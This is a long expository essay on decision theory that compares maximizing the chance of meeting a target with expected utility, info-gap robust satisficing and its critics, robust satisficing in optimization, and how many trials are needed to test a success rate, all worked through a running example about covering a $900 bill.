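Jaillet and colleagues recommend their kind of criterion when the size of a miss makes no difference to the decision-maker. For example, if a funding agency rejects every late application, being a minute late is as bad for an applicant as being a week late. She should care only about her chance of being on time. Minimizing her expected lateness could lead her to choose a plan that is usually a few minutes late over one that is usually on time but occasionally very late.

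Missing a money target is rarely a total failure, because even an insufficient sum can be spent on something else. The person with the $900 bill can judge how much the size of a shortfall matters by what it would cost her. If she faces a flat penalty of $200 for paying less than the full amount, A and D each cost her $20 on average. If she instead has to pay 20% interest on whatever she still owes, A costs her $18 on average and D only $2. If she faces both charges, A costs $38 on average and D costs $22, so she could accept D and reject A if she were willing to risk an average cost of up to $25.

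## When the threshold itself is uncertain

The person in the example knows that she needs $900, but people often have to act before they know how much will be enough. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) contrasts government contractors, who often have exact specifications, with commercial firms, which usually have to guess what their customers require. When the threshold is uncertain, the probability of success behaves much more like an ordinary expected utility.

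### A fixed threshold as a step in utility

Even with a fixed threshold, choosing the option most likely to succeed maximizes expected utility under Simon's two-valued pay-off. The graph of that pay-off, U(x), is a single step from 0 to 1 at t, and

E[U(X)] = 1 × P(X ≥ t) + 0 × P(X < t) = P(X ≥ t)

Few people have preferences as abrupt as that, but the step becomes a slope if they are unsure where the threshold is.

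### A bill that has not arrived

Suppose the person is expecting a bill for some amount between $800 and $1,000, with every amount in that range equally likely, and has to choose an option before it arrives. Call the unknown amount T. The chance that x dollars will cover the bill is

U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

The chance that an amount is enough is 0% up to $800, rises in a straight line to 100% at $1,000, and stays there. So $900 has a 50% chance of being enough.

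| Option | Chance of covering a $900 bill | Chance of covering the unknown bill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 |

A is now almost twice as likely to succeed as B, because A's $1,000 covers any bill she might receive. B's payment is still certain, but she no longer knows whether it is enough. A more precise estimate of the bill would not necessarily make B more likely to succeed. If the bill were equally likely to be anything from $890 to $910, B's $900 would still be enough only half the time. As long as the bill cannot exceed $1,000, B is more likely to succeed than A only if she is more than 90% sure that the bill is at most $900.

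To get the figures in the last column, multiply the probability of each outcome by the chance that the outcome is enough, and add up the results. In general,

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x | X = x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. If T is independent of X, finding out what an option paid tells her nothing about the bill, so P(T ≤ x | X = x) is simply P(T ≤ x), or U(x). Therefore

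P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = E[U(X)]

Someone who maximizes her chance of meeting an uncertain target is maximizing expected utility, provided the target is independent of the outcome of her action. Her utility for an outcome x is the probability that the target is no higher than x, so her utility function is the target's cumulative distribution function.

### Reading a utility function as a target

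*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) showed that the argument also works backward. Any utility function that increases with money and has a lowest and a highest value can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the agent's preferences. The rescaled function has every property of a cumulative distribution function, apart from a technical condition about jumps. One can therefore imagine a target with that distribution, independent of the agent's options. On this scale, each option's expected utility is the probability that it meets the target.

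Castagnoli and Li Calzi proved this for prospects with known probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to Leonard Savage's theory, in which the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities. If an agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, no observer can tell from those choices whether the agent is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting a target. Bordley and LiCalzi also mention a closely related approach that the economist Karl Borch published in 1968.

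The result is less surprising given how decision analysts measure utility. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then ask the agent what chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would be exactly as good as getting x for certain. If the answer is 30%, the utility of x is 0.3. Some analysts already called this number a "preference probability", but they distinguished it from real probabilities because it was not the probability of any event. When the target is uncertain, there is such an event, namely that x turns out to be enough.

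However, the target may have little to do with what the agent needs. Suppose the person has square-root utility and the possible prizes run from $0 to $100,000. Rescaling gives U(x) = √(x/100,000), so options A to D score 0.090, 0.095, 0.010 and 0.094, in the same order as before. On this reading, her target has an even chance of being above $25,000, although her bill is only $900. Adding a $1 million prize to the list would cut the chance that $900 meets the target from 9.5% to 3%, even though her preferences had not changed. She could sensibly require a 90% chance of covering the unknown bill, because the bill is a real amount that she can estimate, but she could not sensibly require a 90% chance of meeting such a target.

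Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested three things the target might stand for: what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, a threshold she knows only imperfectly, or the kind of prize someone in her position could fairly expect. They admitted that none of the three fully convinced them. The second describes the person waiting for her bill. The other two are harder to check, since no document states what a fair expectation is.

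A utility function without an upper limit can't be read as the probability of meeting an uncertain threshold, because it can't be rescaled to have an upper limit of 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi answer that any realistic set of prizes has a limit. The bounded function n/(n + 1) from the paperclip dispute can be read this way, and it describes an AI with a 10% chance of needing more than nine paperclips.

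### Ranking options and stopping the search

The equivalence is between two ways of ranking options. Simon's agent does not rank options, so satisficing and maximizing remain different. Bordley and LiCalzi explicitly keep optimization as the standard of rational choice, and their agent compares all the available actions and takes the one most likely to meet the target.

If the required level is 40%, for instance, the person waiting for her bill might stop at D, which gives her a 45% chance, when A would have given her 90%. Whether stopping is sensible depends on how much time, effort or money searching takes and on the chance of finding something better, and P(X ≥ T) includes neither.

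The required chance of success is also an addition to the theory. Someone who only maximizes P(X ≥ T) maximizes an expected utility, so free information cannot hurt her. If she also requires a 90% chance of success at every stage, free information can hurt her, as in Blau's dilemma.

The equivalence does offer another way to find out what someone wants. Most people would rather estimate what a bill will come to than state the utility of $900. Bordley and LiCalzi think this could also help groups, and imagine three executives discussing the lowest acceptable profit for their firm. One puts it somewhere between 8% and 12%, another between 9% and 11%, and the third between 10% and 14%. As utility functions, these would look like three sets of tastes. But if the executives share a target, they disagree about a fact, and the others can ask the third for his evidence that anything below 10% is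 unacceptable. If each executive instead has his own target, such as his own promotion, the utility functions describe a real conflict of interest, which restating them as probabilities won't resolve.

### How the target's shape affects risk-taking

An extra dollar helps only if it brings the person up to the target. The slope of U at any amount is therefore the target's probability density there, or how likely the target is to be near that amount. If her bill is equally likely to be any amount from $800 to $1,000, the slope is constant over that range, and she cares only about the average payment as long as all the possible payments fall within it.

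Suppose instead that bills near $800 are the most likely and that the density falls steadily to zero at $1,000. Then $900 has a 75% chance of being enough. An even chance of $800 or $1,000 covers the bill only half the time, so she would prefer a certain $900, which makes her risk-averse. If bills near $1,000 are the most likely and the density falls steadily to zero at $800, $900 has only a 25% chance of being enough, and she would prefer the gamble.

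Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat the benchmark as a rival lottery that the agent tries to beat. They describe a risk-averse agent as someone who believes in Murphy's law and has a pessimistic benchmark, meaning one that will probably turn out low. Calling the benchmark pessimistic is misleading for a person with a bill to pay, because a low target is good news for her. She is cautious because a modest sum will probably be enough.

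If the most likely bill is in the middle of the range, the curve is S-shaped. Suppose the density rises in a straight line from zero at $800 to a peak at $900 and falls back to zero at $1,000. Then $850 has a 12.5% chance of being enough, $900 has a 50% chance and $950 has an 87.5% chance.

- Offered $950 for certain or an even chance of $900 or $1,000, she takes the $950, since the gamble has only a 75% chance of covering the bill.
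- Offered $850 for certain or an even chance of $800 or $900, she takes the gamble, which doubles her chance to 25%.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as cautious about gains and bold about losses in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. Bordley and LiCalzi get the same pattern by assuming that people's most likely target is what they already have. Prospect theory's value curve is also steeper for losses than for gains. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest, without offering data, that this may come partly from experimenting on students, who have little money. A student cannot lose much more than she owns but could gain a great deal, so her target's distribution stretches further upward than downward.

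Targets also become harder to predict the further away they are. Bordley and LiCalzi model this with a normally distributed target whose mean drifts at random. If the target's variance is v₀ today and each period's drift has variance σ², the variance t periods ahead is v₀ + tσ². Suppose the person's bill has a mean of $900 and a standard deviation of $50 today, and its mean drifts with a standard deviation of $50 a month. For a bill due today, an even chance of $900 or $1,000 is worth the same to her as a certain $932. For a bill due in three months, the standard deviation is $100 and the same gamble is worth $944. The curve is flatter for the later bill, so she is less averse to risk above the mean and less keen on it below the mean.

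### Utility with a jump

Between the abrupt step and the smooth curve there are utility functions that slope for most of their length but jump at one point. In 2008 the economists Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven arrived at one by adding two terms to expected utility, a bonus μ for success and a penalty λ for failure:

V(X) = E[u(X)] + μP(X ≥ t) − λP(X < t)

An outcome that reaches the threshold contributes u(x) + μ, and one that misses it contributes u(x) − λ. V is therefore also an expected utility, with a utility function that jumps by μ + λ at the threshold. The bonus μ and the penalty λ affect the agent's choices only through their sum. Raising the bonus by $50 and lowering the penalty by $50 would add $50 to the value of every option, which would not change their ranking.

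A flat $200 fee for missing the $900 bill creates a jump of this kind. If utility is otherwise proportional to money, A is worth $900 − $20 = $880, B $900, C $1,000 − $198 = $802 and D $890 − $20 = $870. The fee moves C from best of the four to worst, and any fee above about $101 puts B ahead of C. Unlike the pure step function, this one ranks A above D, because utility still varies with the amount of money on each side of the threshold.

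The fee also makes her take risks just below the threshold and avoid them just above it. If she has a certain $899, she keeps $699 after the fee. An even chance of $850 or $900 is worth $775 on average after the fee, so she would rather gamble, although the gamble pays $24 less on average before the fee. If she has a certain $901, she would turn down an even chance of $850 or $1,000, although that gamble pays $24 more on average before the fee.

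In terms of targets, the size of a jump at $900 is the probability that the target is *exactly* $900. Suppose the person waiting for her bill is 80% sure that it will be exactly $900 and otherwise thinks any amount from $800 to $1,000 is equally likely. Then $900 has a 90% chance of being enough, and B ties with A. If she is more than 80% sure, B is better. If she is 100% sure, the whole curve is the step function.

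### Gambling to escape failure

Things other than a jump can also make someone switch between seeking and avoiding risk at a threshold. In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) try to explain this switch. They keep all the axioms of expected utility, take as given a threshold that separates success from failure, and look at gambles with one outcome on each side of it. As the chance of success rises, a person may go from seeking risk to avoiding it, or the other way round.

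They distinguish four attitudes. Someone who shows *failure avoidance* will gamble for any success, however small, if failure is likely enough, but becomes cautious when success is likely. *Success attachment* involves the same switch, but over failures that miss by however little. *Failure resignation* and *success seeking* are the corresponding attitudes with the switch reversed, so that the person gambles only when success is likely. Each one requires a particular utility function:

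| Attitude | As success becomes more likely, the person starts to | Utility function if it has no jump |
|---|---|---|
| Failure avoidance | avoid risk | grows steeper toward the threshold from below; slope drops at the threshold |
| Success attachment | avoid risk | grows flatter above the threshold; slope rises at the threshold |
| Failure resignation | seek risk | grows flatter toward the threshold from below; slope rises at the threshold |
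| Success seeking | seek risk | grows steeper above the threshold; slope drops at the threshold |

(The 2022 paper used the term "failure acceptance" for failure resignation. A later appendix to *Attitudes towards success and failure*, on the American Economic Association's website, has the new name.)

The slope of utility cannot both drop and rise at the same point, so a person cannot show both failure avoidance and success attachment there unless her utility jumps. The S-shaped curve of prospect theory is a case of failure avoidance because it bends sharply at the boundary between losses and gains. Alaoui and Penta show that this part of prospect theory fits within the standard axioms, although economists usually present the theory as a departure from expected utility.

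*Attitudes Toward Success and Failure*, slides about the paper from July 2026, works through an example of failure avoidance. In it, x is the distance from the threshold, and utility is −ln(1 − x) below the threshold and x/2 above it. If x is measured in hundreds of dollars from $900, then $1,000 is x = 1 and $800 is x = −1.

- With a 75% chance of $1,000 and a 25% chance of $800, the average is $950. The gamble's expected utility is 0.202 and the utility of a certain $950 is 0.250, so the person takes the certain amount.
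- With a 25% chance of $1,000 and a 75% chance of $800, the average is $850. The gamble's expected utility is −0.395 and the utility of a certain $850 is −0.405, so she gambles.

The slides compare her to a student who takes a risky resit instead of accepting a failing grade.

Alaoui and Penta point out that a sharper bend at the threshold can, surprisingly, make her less willing to gamble to escape failure. Suppose utility above the threshold is x/4 instead of x/2. Failures now weigh more heavily compared with successes, which economists call greater loss aversion. But the expected utility of the second gamble falls to −0.457, and she accepts the certain $850 because success is now worth too little to her to justify the risk.

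### When the target moves with the outcome

The proof that P(X ≥ T) equals E[U(X)] assumed that the target is independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi use inflation to show what goes wrong when it isn't. If two portfolios earn the same return in dollars, but one earns it when prices are rising fast and the other when prices are stable, the two returns will not buy the same amount.

Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and the person's bill will be $1,080 under high inflation and $900 under low. One investment pays $1,200 under high inflation and $960 under low. Another pays $960 under high inflation and $1,200 under low. Each has an even chance of paying $960 or $1,200, so any utility function for dollars ranks them equally. But the first always covers the bill, while the second covers it only under low inflation. Treating the bill as independent of the payoffs would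 wrongly give each investment a 75% chance of covering it.

She can fix this by setting a separate target for each state of the world and weighting the results by the probabilities of the states:

P(X ≥ T) = P(X ≥ T_H | H)P(H) + P(X ≥ T_L | L)P(L)

where H and L are high and low inflation. This is equivalent to having a different utility function in each state. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, proved that, when at least three states matter and some technical conditions hold, ranking options by their chance of beating a benchmark always amounts to maximizing a state-dependent expected utility of this kind. The ordinary version, with one utility function for all states, corresponds to an independent benchmark.

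She can instead change the units by dividing the amounts in the high-inflation state by 1.2, since prices there are 20% higher. Her bill is then $900 in both states. The first investment pays $1,000 or $960, and the second pays $800 or $1,200. The target is fixed again, so the simple step function gives the right answer.

A target that depends on the outcome sometimes causes no problem. Suppose a person starts with a target and, after seeing the outcome, moves it 40% of the way toward that outcome. If her target was $900 and she gets $1,000, it rises to $940, which she has still met. If she gets $800, it falls to $860, which she has still missed. As long as she moves the target less than the whole way to the outcome, she succeeds in exactly the same cases as before, and Bordley and LiCalzi show that she can use the original target.

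A person's target may instead depend on the whole gamble, so that being offered a better gamble changes what she counts as success before she knows the result. Her preferences may then violate independence, which can make her prefer not to receive free information. Castagnoli and Li Calzi used targets of this kind to reinterpret Mark Machina's more general theory of choice, which can explain several common violations of independence.

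### Several requirements at once

With a single amount of money, the person either meets the target or falls below it. If she is comparing jobs and has targets for both salary and climate, a job can meet one and miss the other. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note two natural ways to score a job in this case, by its chance of meeting every target or by its chance of meeting at least one. Suppose one job has a 50% chance of meeting both targets and a 50% chance of meeting neither, while another is certain to meet exactly one. The first job has the better chance of meeting every target (50% to 0%), but the second has the better chance of meeting at least one (100% to 50%).

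Some utility functions for several attributes also can't be read as the chance of meeting every target. Suppose a commuter assigns a utility of 0.8 to having only a bus pass or only a bicycle, 1 to having both and 0 to having neither. If these were chances of having everything he needs, there would be an 80% chance that he doesn't need a bicycle and an 80% chance that he doesn't need a bus pass. There would then be at least a 60% chance that he needs neither, so having neither should have a utility of at least 0.6, not 0. The interpretation fails because he needs only one of them to get to work.

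A more flexible approach solves the commuter's problem by assigning a value to each combination of targets he might meet. According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, this approach requires less caution than the first but still cannot reproduce every utility function.

Bordley and LiCalzi suggest borrowing a method from engineers, who calculate the chance that a machine will fail by looking at the ways its parts can fail. A house buyer might decide that a house is worthwhile if it has a reasonable price, or if it has both a good location and adequate facilities. If these three conditions are independent and their chances are 50%, 60% and 70% respectively, the house has a 71% chance of being worthwhile. If the buyer insisted on all three, the chance would be 21%.

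## When the probabilities cannot be trusted

A's 10% chance of failure may be only an estimate, perhaps based on a friend's guess or a handful of past cases. A only just passes the expected-value rule. If its true chance of success is 89%, its expected value falls from $900 to $890 and it is no longer good enough. It also fails the success-probability rule if the person requires a 90% chance of success.

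A gamble with a 98% chance of $1,000 would be less sensitive to errors in her estimate. Its expected value is $980, and it would still be good enough even if her estimate were 8 percentage points too high and the true chance were only 90%.

### The largest error an action can withstand

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built a theory of decision on margins like this one. He called it info-gap theory, after the gap between what an agent knows and what she would need to know. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, measures the margin in a way that comes down to four steps:

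1. The agent makes a best estimate of the uncertain quantity, such as a 98% chance of success.
2. She draws up a family of ranges around the estimate. The range of size h might contain every probability within h of 98%. The range of size zero contains only the estimate, and each larger range contains all the smaller ones.
3. She sets a threshold, such as an expected value of $900.
4. She looks for the largest range in which even the worst case reaches the threshold. The size of that range is the action's robustness.

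In symbols, the robustness of action a is

ĥ(a) = max{h : R(a, u) ≥ t for every u in U(h)}

where u is the uncertain quantity, U(h) is the range of size h, and R(a, u) is the result of the action if the quantity turns out to be u. For the 98% gamble, the worst case in a range of size h is an expected value of $1,000 × (0.98 − h). This is at least $900 as long as h is no more than 0.08.

Robust satisficing means choosing the action with the greatest robustness. The agent still maximizes, but she maximizes the error she can tolerate rather than the result she hopes for. She does not have to say how likely an error is or how large it could be.

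An action has no robustness if its estimated result only just reaches the threshold, as A's does. Lowering the threshold adds more robustness to some actions than to others. With a threshold of $850, A can withstand an error of 5 percentage points. D, which failed at $900, can now withstand an error of 40 percentage points, because a 50% chance of $900 and a 50% chance of $800 still average $850.

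The most robust action can therefore change with the threshold. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, describes an "innovation dilemma", in which a new method looks better than the familiar one but is much less certain. Suppose the familiar method should earn $1,000, with errors of around $50, and the new one $1,200, with errors of around $200. If robustness is the distance from the estimate to the threshold divided by the typical error, then at a threshold of $900 the familiar method has a robustness of 2 and the new one 1.5. At $950, the values are 1 and 1.25. Someone who needs $900 should therefore keep the familiar method, while someone who needs $950 should switch.

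### Choosing how to measure the error

A 2% chance of $100,000 has an expected value of $2,000 and passes until its chance of success falls to 0.9%, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. Measured in percentage points, the 98% chance of $1,000 is about seven times as robust. Relative to the starting probability, the 2% gamble is more robust, because it can lose 55% of its chance of success and still pass, while the 98% gamble can lose only 8%.

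| Largest error that still passes | 98% chance of $1,000 | 2% chance of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of success, in points | 8 | 1.1 |
| Fall in the chance of success, relative to the estimate | 8% | 55% |
| Rise in the chance of failure, relative to the estimate | 400% | 1.1% |
| Factor by which the odds of success can shrink | 5.4 | 2.2 |

The second and third rows both use proportional errors, but their results differ because one applies the errors to the chance of success and the other to the chance of failure. Ben-Haim's lecture notes apply proportional errors to the chances of winning prizes, and allow larger errors for lotteries that are harder to understand.

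Knowing where the estimates came from can help the agent choose. If each came from 100 trials, both have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of 1.1 points would not be surprising, a drop of 8 points would be very surprising, and the first gamble is safer. If the 2% came from the records of a lottery with millions of past tickets, an error of 1.1 points would be extremely surprising, and the second gamble might be safer. But info-gap theory is meant for agents who know very little, and an agent who knows nothing about the source has little basis for choosing a measure.

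Requiring robustness also does not stop the expected-value rule from accepting long shots like the second gamble. If the person instead requires a 90% chance of getting $900, the first gamble still has a margin of 8 percentage points, while the second fails even if its estimated probability is correct.

### The case for robust satisficing as a norm

Simon recommended satisficing to agents who lack the time and computing power to find the best option. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) go further in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, arguing that even an agent with unlimited computing power should aim for a robustly satisfactory result when there are no meaningful probabilities to use.

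Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. The textbook method is to score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores and weights are guesses, since she is 17 and her interests may change. She cannot put a sensible probability on getting along with her roommate, or even list everything that might affect her happiness. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that she ask how wrong her guesses could be before a college stopped being acceptable. If she wants to study field biology, a college with three field biologists is a safer choice than a college with one, because it would still suit her if one of them left.

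They give similar advice to someone saving for retirement. She could decide that she needs $1 million and look for the strategy that would provide it under the widest range of conditions, instead of the one with the highest expected return.

Schwartz and colleagues deny that "the widest range" must really mean "the most likely range". Someone can estimate that the sea will rise 1 cm per decade, admit that she has no idea how wrong the figure is, and still work out, without using probabilities, which coastal plan tolerates the largest error.

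It is harder to compare the colleges without using probabilities. Suppose the student learns that all three biologists at the first college are about to retire, while the one at the second has just arrived and plans to stay. It would still take more departures to leave the first college without a biologist, but she would be foolish to take comfort in that. Counting departures was a good guide only while she had no reason to think they were more likely at one college than the other.

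### When a more robust action is more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim argues that greater robustness often brings a greater probability of success, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He calls robustness a "proxy" for probability in those cases.

His example of dividing a budget between safe and risky assets shows how this can happen. Suppose an investor has $1,000 and needs $1,200. A bond repays $1.10 per dollar, and he estimates that a risky asset will repay $1.50. If he puts half his money into the asset, it must repay at least $1.30 per dollar. If he puts in everything, it needs to repay only $1.20. The second plan tolerates a larger error in his estimate. It also succeeds whenever the first does, so its probability of success cannot be lower, whatever the asset's true prospects.

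If he needs only $1,000, the order reverses. The half-and-half plan now works if the asset repays at least $0.90 per dollar, while the all-in plan works only if it repays at least $1.00. Putting everything into the bond is better still, because that plan cannot fail.

Ben-Haim's proxy theorem generalizes this argument. Under its conditions, a more robust action is at least as likely to succeed as a less robust one. The main conditions are that the uncertainty can be reduced to a single number, that the agent uses the same family of ranges for every action, and that the ranges grow without sudden jumps.

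These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose the investor could also bet against the asset and get his $1,200 unless the asset repays more than $1.90. This bet is more robust than the all-in plan, because it tolerates an error of $0.40 rather than $0.30. But if the asset will most probably repay $2, the all-in plan is more likely to succeed. The argument works when errors in the same direction threaten both actions, because the more robust one then succeeds whenever the other does.

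Another reason the theorem doesn't cover the two gambles is that each has its own uncertain probability. Ben-Haim offers a second result for actions with separate uncertainties. If their outcomes follow distributions of the same shape, differing only in mean and spread, the action whose mean is more standard deviations above the threshold is more likely to succeed. If the two methods in the innovation dilemma have normally distributed earnings, their scores of 2 and 1.5 at the $900 threshold mean success rates of about 98% and 93%. The agent doesn't need to know the shape, only that both actions share it. But if her estimates of the means and standard deviations are badly wrong, the more robust action may be less likely to succeed.

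### The dispute over local robustness

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long criticized info-gap theory, chiefly for this weakness. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) objects that the method examines only the neighborhood of an estimate that may be very poor under the theory's own assumptions.

Suppose a price could be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the agent's best estimate is $50. One plan works if the price is between $40 and $60. Another works at every price except those between $55 and $56. The first has a robustness of $10 and the second $5, so robust satisficing selects the first, although the second works across 99% of the range. Sniedovich proved that extending the range of possible prices would make no difference, because the calculation depends only on the failure nearest the estimate.

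The recommendation can also change greatly with the estimate. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides his money between two assets and needs a value of at least 10 per unit invested. If he estimates their values at 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% into the first asset. If he estimates 11 and 19, the same formula puts in 10%. Sniedovich concludes that if the estimate is good, the uncertainty is not severe, and if it is poor, the theory has no reason to concentrate on the values around it. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls such methods "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty.

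Ben-Haim answered in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that when nobody knows the maximum error, it is sensible to ask how wrong a model can be. If the answer is "only slightly", the agent should have confidence only near the estimate, but if it is "enormously", she can have confidence over a wide area, so the method is not inherently local.

This reply is fair when the robustness is plainly large, as it would be for a plan that worked at any price from $1 to $99. It doesn't justify choosing the more robust of the two plans above, which still fails over most of the range. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large. To do that, she needs some idea of how far off her estimate is likely to be, which she was assumed to lack.

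Sniedovich's other main criticism is that info-gap theory is not new. He showed that it is a special case of the max-min rule, which selects the action with the best worst case. In this version, the agent chooses both an action and a range. The score is the size of the range if the action reaches the threshold everywhere in the range, and zero otherwise. Maximizing the worst score gives the same answer as Ben-Haim's method.

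The proof is correct, but robust satisficing can still choose differently from max-min as people usually apply it, with one fixed range of errors. Suppose the probability estimate for each gamble could be wrong by up to 1 percentage point. The worst expected values are $970 for the 98% gamble and $1,000 for the 2% gamble, so max-min selects the second. With a threshold of $900, robust satisficing selects the first, because its estimate can be 8 points too high before the expected value falls below the threshold, compared with 1.1 points for the second. Ben-Haim recommends max-min when the agent can identify a meaningful worst case, and his own method when she cannot.

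### Counting the probabilities under which an action passes

The agent can count how often an action is good enough across all the probabilities that her evidence allows, instead of working outward from one estimate. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this form of robust satisficing as a guide to long-term policy on matters such as climate change. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation that tests policies against large numbers of simulated futures. One study they describe compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

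This approach avoids Sniedovich's objection to a single estimate, but the agent must decide how to space the possibilities she counts. Suppose the evidence shows only that A fails somewhere between 1 time in 5 and 1 time in 50, so its chance of success is between 80% and 98%. A is good enough if that chance is at least 90%. If she spaces the possibilities evenly by chance of success, A is good enough in 44% of the range. If she spaces them evenly by the number of tries per failure, from 5 to 50, A is good enough from 10 upward, which is 89% of the range.

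Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such count brings back the precise probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. If the agent treats the weights as probabilities, she can use them to average the chances. Equal weights on every chance between 80% and 98% give an average of 89%, so A has an expected value of $890 and is not good enough. Equal weights on the number of tries give an average of about 95%, so A is good enough.

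Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible way to avoid this problem, though they are unsure how many readers it will persuade. The weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the candidate chances is correct. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence supports the whole range of chances and no single figure within it. If they are right, a weight measures how much of the range favors an action, not how likely anything is. This does not help when the agent counts possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

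They then ask why the agent should count the cases in which an action is good enough rather than those in which it is best. They compare the candidate probabilities to voters. Suppose 40% of them favor a carbon tax alone and 60% favor combining it with a subsidy. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions, one with a slightly larger subsidy, each version may get 30% of the votes, and the tax alone wins. This can't happen if each voter approves every policy that reaches a fixed threshold, because approving one version doesn't take votes from the other.

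The threshold has to stay the same whatever policies are available. Robust Decision Making usually measures regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available, so adding a new policy can make an old one unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a good reason to use an absolute threshold instead, especially when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. A planet too hot to live on would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it. They do not go as far as endorsing robust satisficing, because other voting methods may do better without using a threshold.

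### Robust satisficing in optimization

Companies often estimate probabilities from past data and then choose the plan that would have done best on those data. The chosen plan tends to do worse than expected, because chance patterns in the data often made it look better than it is. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, tackle it by accepting a somewhat worse result on past data in exchange for protection against error. The planner sets a target cost τ, no lower than the best cost achievable on the data, and looks for the plan with the smallest k such that

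expected cost under P ≤ τ + k × Δ(P, P̂)

for every possible distribution P. Here P̂ is the distribution in the past data and Δ measures how far P is from it. The number k, which they call fragility, limits how fast the plan can exceed its target as the estimate gets worse.

Ben-Haim's robustness guarantees that an action meets the threshold only for errors up to a certain size, while fragility limits the shortfall for errors of every size. In the running example, the expected value can fall short of the $900 target by at most about $9.20 per percentage point of error for the 98% gamble, $10 for A and $450 for the 2% gamble. A is therefore only slightly more fragile than the 98% gamble, even though it has no robustness. D is infinitely fragile because it misses the target even if the estimate is right.

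The more common method, robust optimization, minimizes the worst expected cost across all probability distributions within a fixed distance of the data. Long and colleagues argue that a target cost is easier to choose than a distance. In their example of robust optimization protecting a planner poorly, a company stocks several locations before it knows demand, and each unit costs $1 in advance or $2 in an emergency.

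Suppose there are ten locations, each with demand of up to 100 units, and the planner guards against total demand of up to 400. Under robust optimization, she orders nothing in advance, because in the worst case the demand appears at only four locations and most of any advance stock is in the wrong place. Under robust satisficing with a target of $100, she orders 10 units for each location. If four locations need 100 units each, which is within the demand she planned for, this costs $820 instead of $800. If all ten do, which exceeds it, this costs $1,900 instead of $2,000.

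Long and colleagues compared robust satisficing with robust optimization on investment and stocking problems and found that robust satisficing performed better on new data. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended robust satisficing to decisions that rely on a prediction model with estimated parameters.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) connects the two kinds of guarantee. Its general formula limits the shortfall from the target to (k × error)ᵖ. With p = 1, the maximum shortfall grows in proportion to the error, as in Long and colleagues' model. As p increases, the guarantee approaches Ben-Haim's, which ensures the target is met for errors up to some limit and guarantees nothing for larger ones. An agent who thinks large errors unlikely can choose a value of p between these extremes.

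Whether robust satisficing and robust optimization give different answers depends on the problem. For a seller who does not know how much buyers are willing to pay, *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves that the two methods can lead to the same way of selling. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives an example from another setting where the only satisficing solution does not have the best worst case at any level of uncertainty.

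The statistical guarantees are less developed. A planner relaxes her target to gain robustness, but *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points out that the first general guarantee, from 2024, only gets weaker as she does so. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead tests the decision rule on data held back from the original estimate and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the probability of missing the target, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. A planner who began with no trustworthy probabilities can then apply the success-probability rule, provided that future cases resemble the ones she held back.

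## Learning from few trials whether an action is good enough

An agent who doesn't trust her estimates can sometimes try an action and see what happens. Suppose the person who needs $900 could test A as often as she liked before committing to it. The number of tries she would need depends on her rule. Under the worst-case rule, no number of successes can show that A never fails, although a single failure shows that it can. The other two rules can be applied with limited evidence, but one requires much more than the other.

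### Counting successes

Suppose she requires a 90% chance of success and wants 95% confidence, meaning that an action below her standard should have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The simplest test is an unbroken run of successes. If an action fails more than 10% of the time, its chance of n successes in a row is below 0.9ⁿ, so she needs

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

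A run of 29 successes without a failure is therefore enough. If she required a 99% chance of success, she would need 299.

Good actions often fail this test. An action with a 98% chance of success has only a 56% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. If she allows one failure, she needs 46 tries, but the same action then passes 77% of the time. Because A's 90% chance of success is exactly at the limit, it will nearly always fail such tests.

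She may instead want to estimate the probability of success, whatever it is. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that after n tries the observed share of successes has at most a 2e^(−2nε²) chance of being wrong by ε or more. With an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it,

n ≥ ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8

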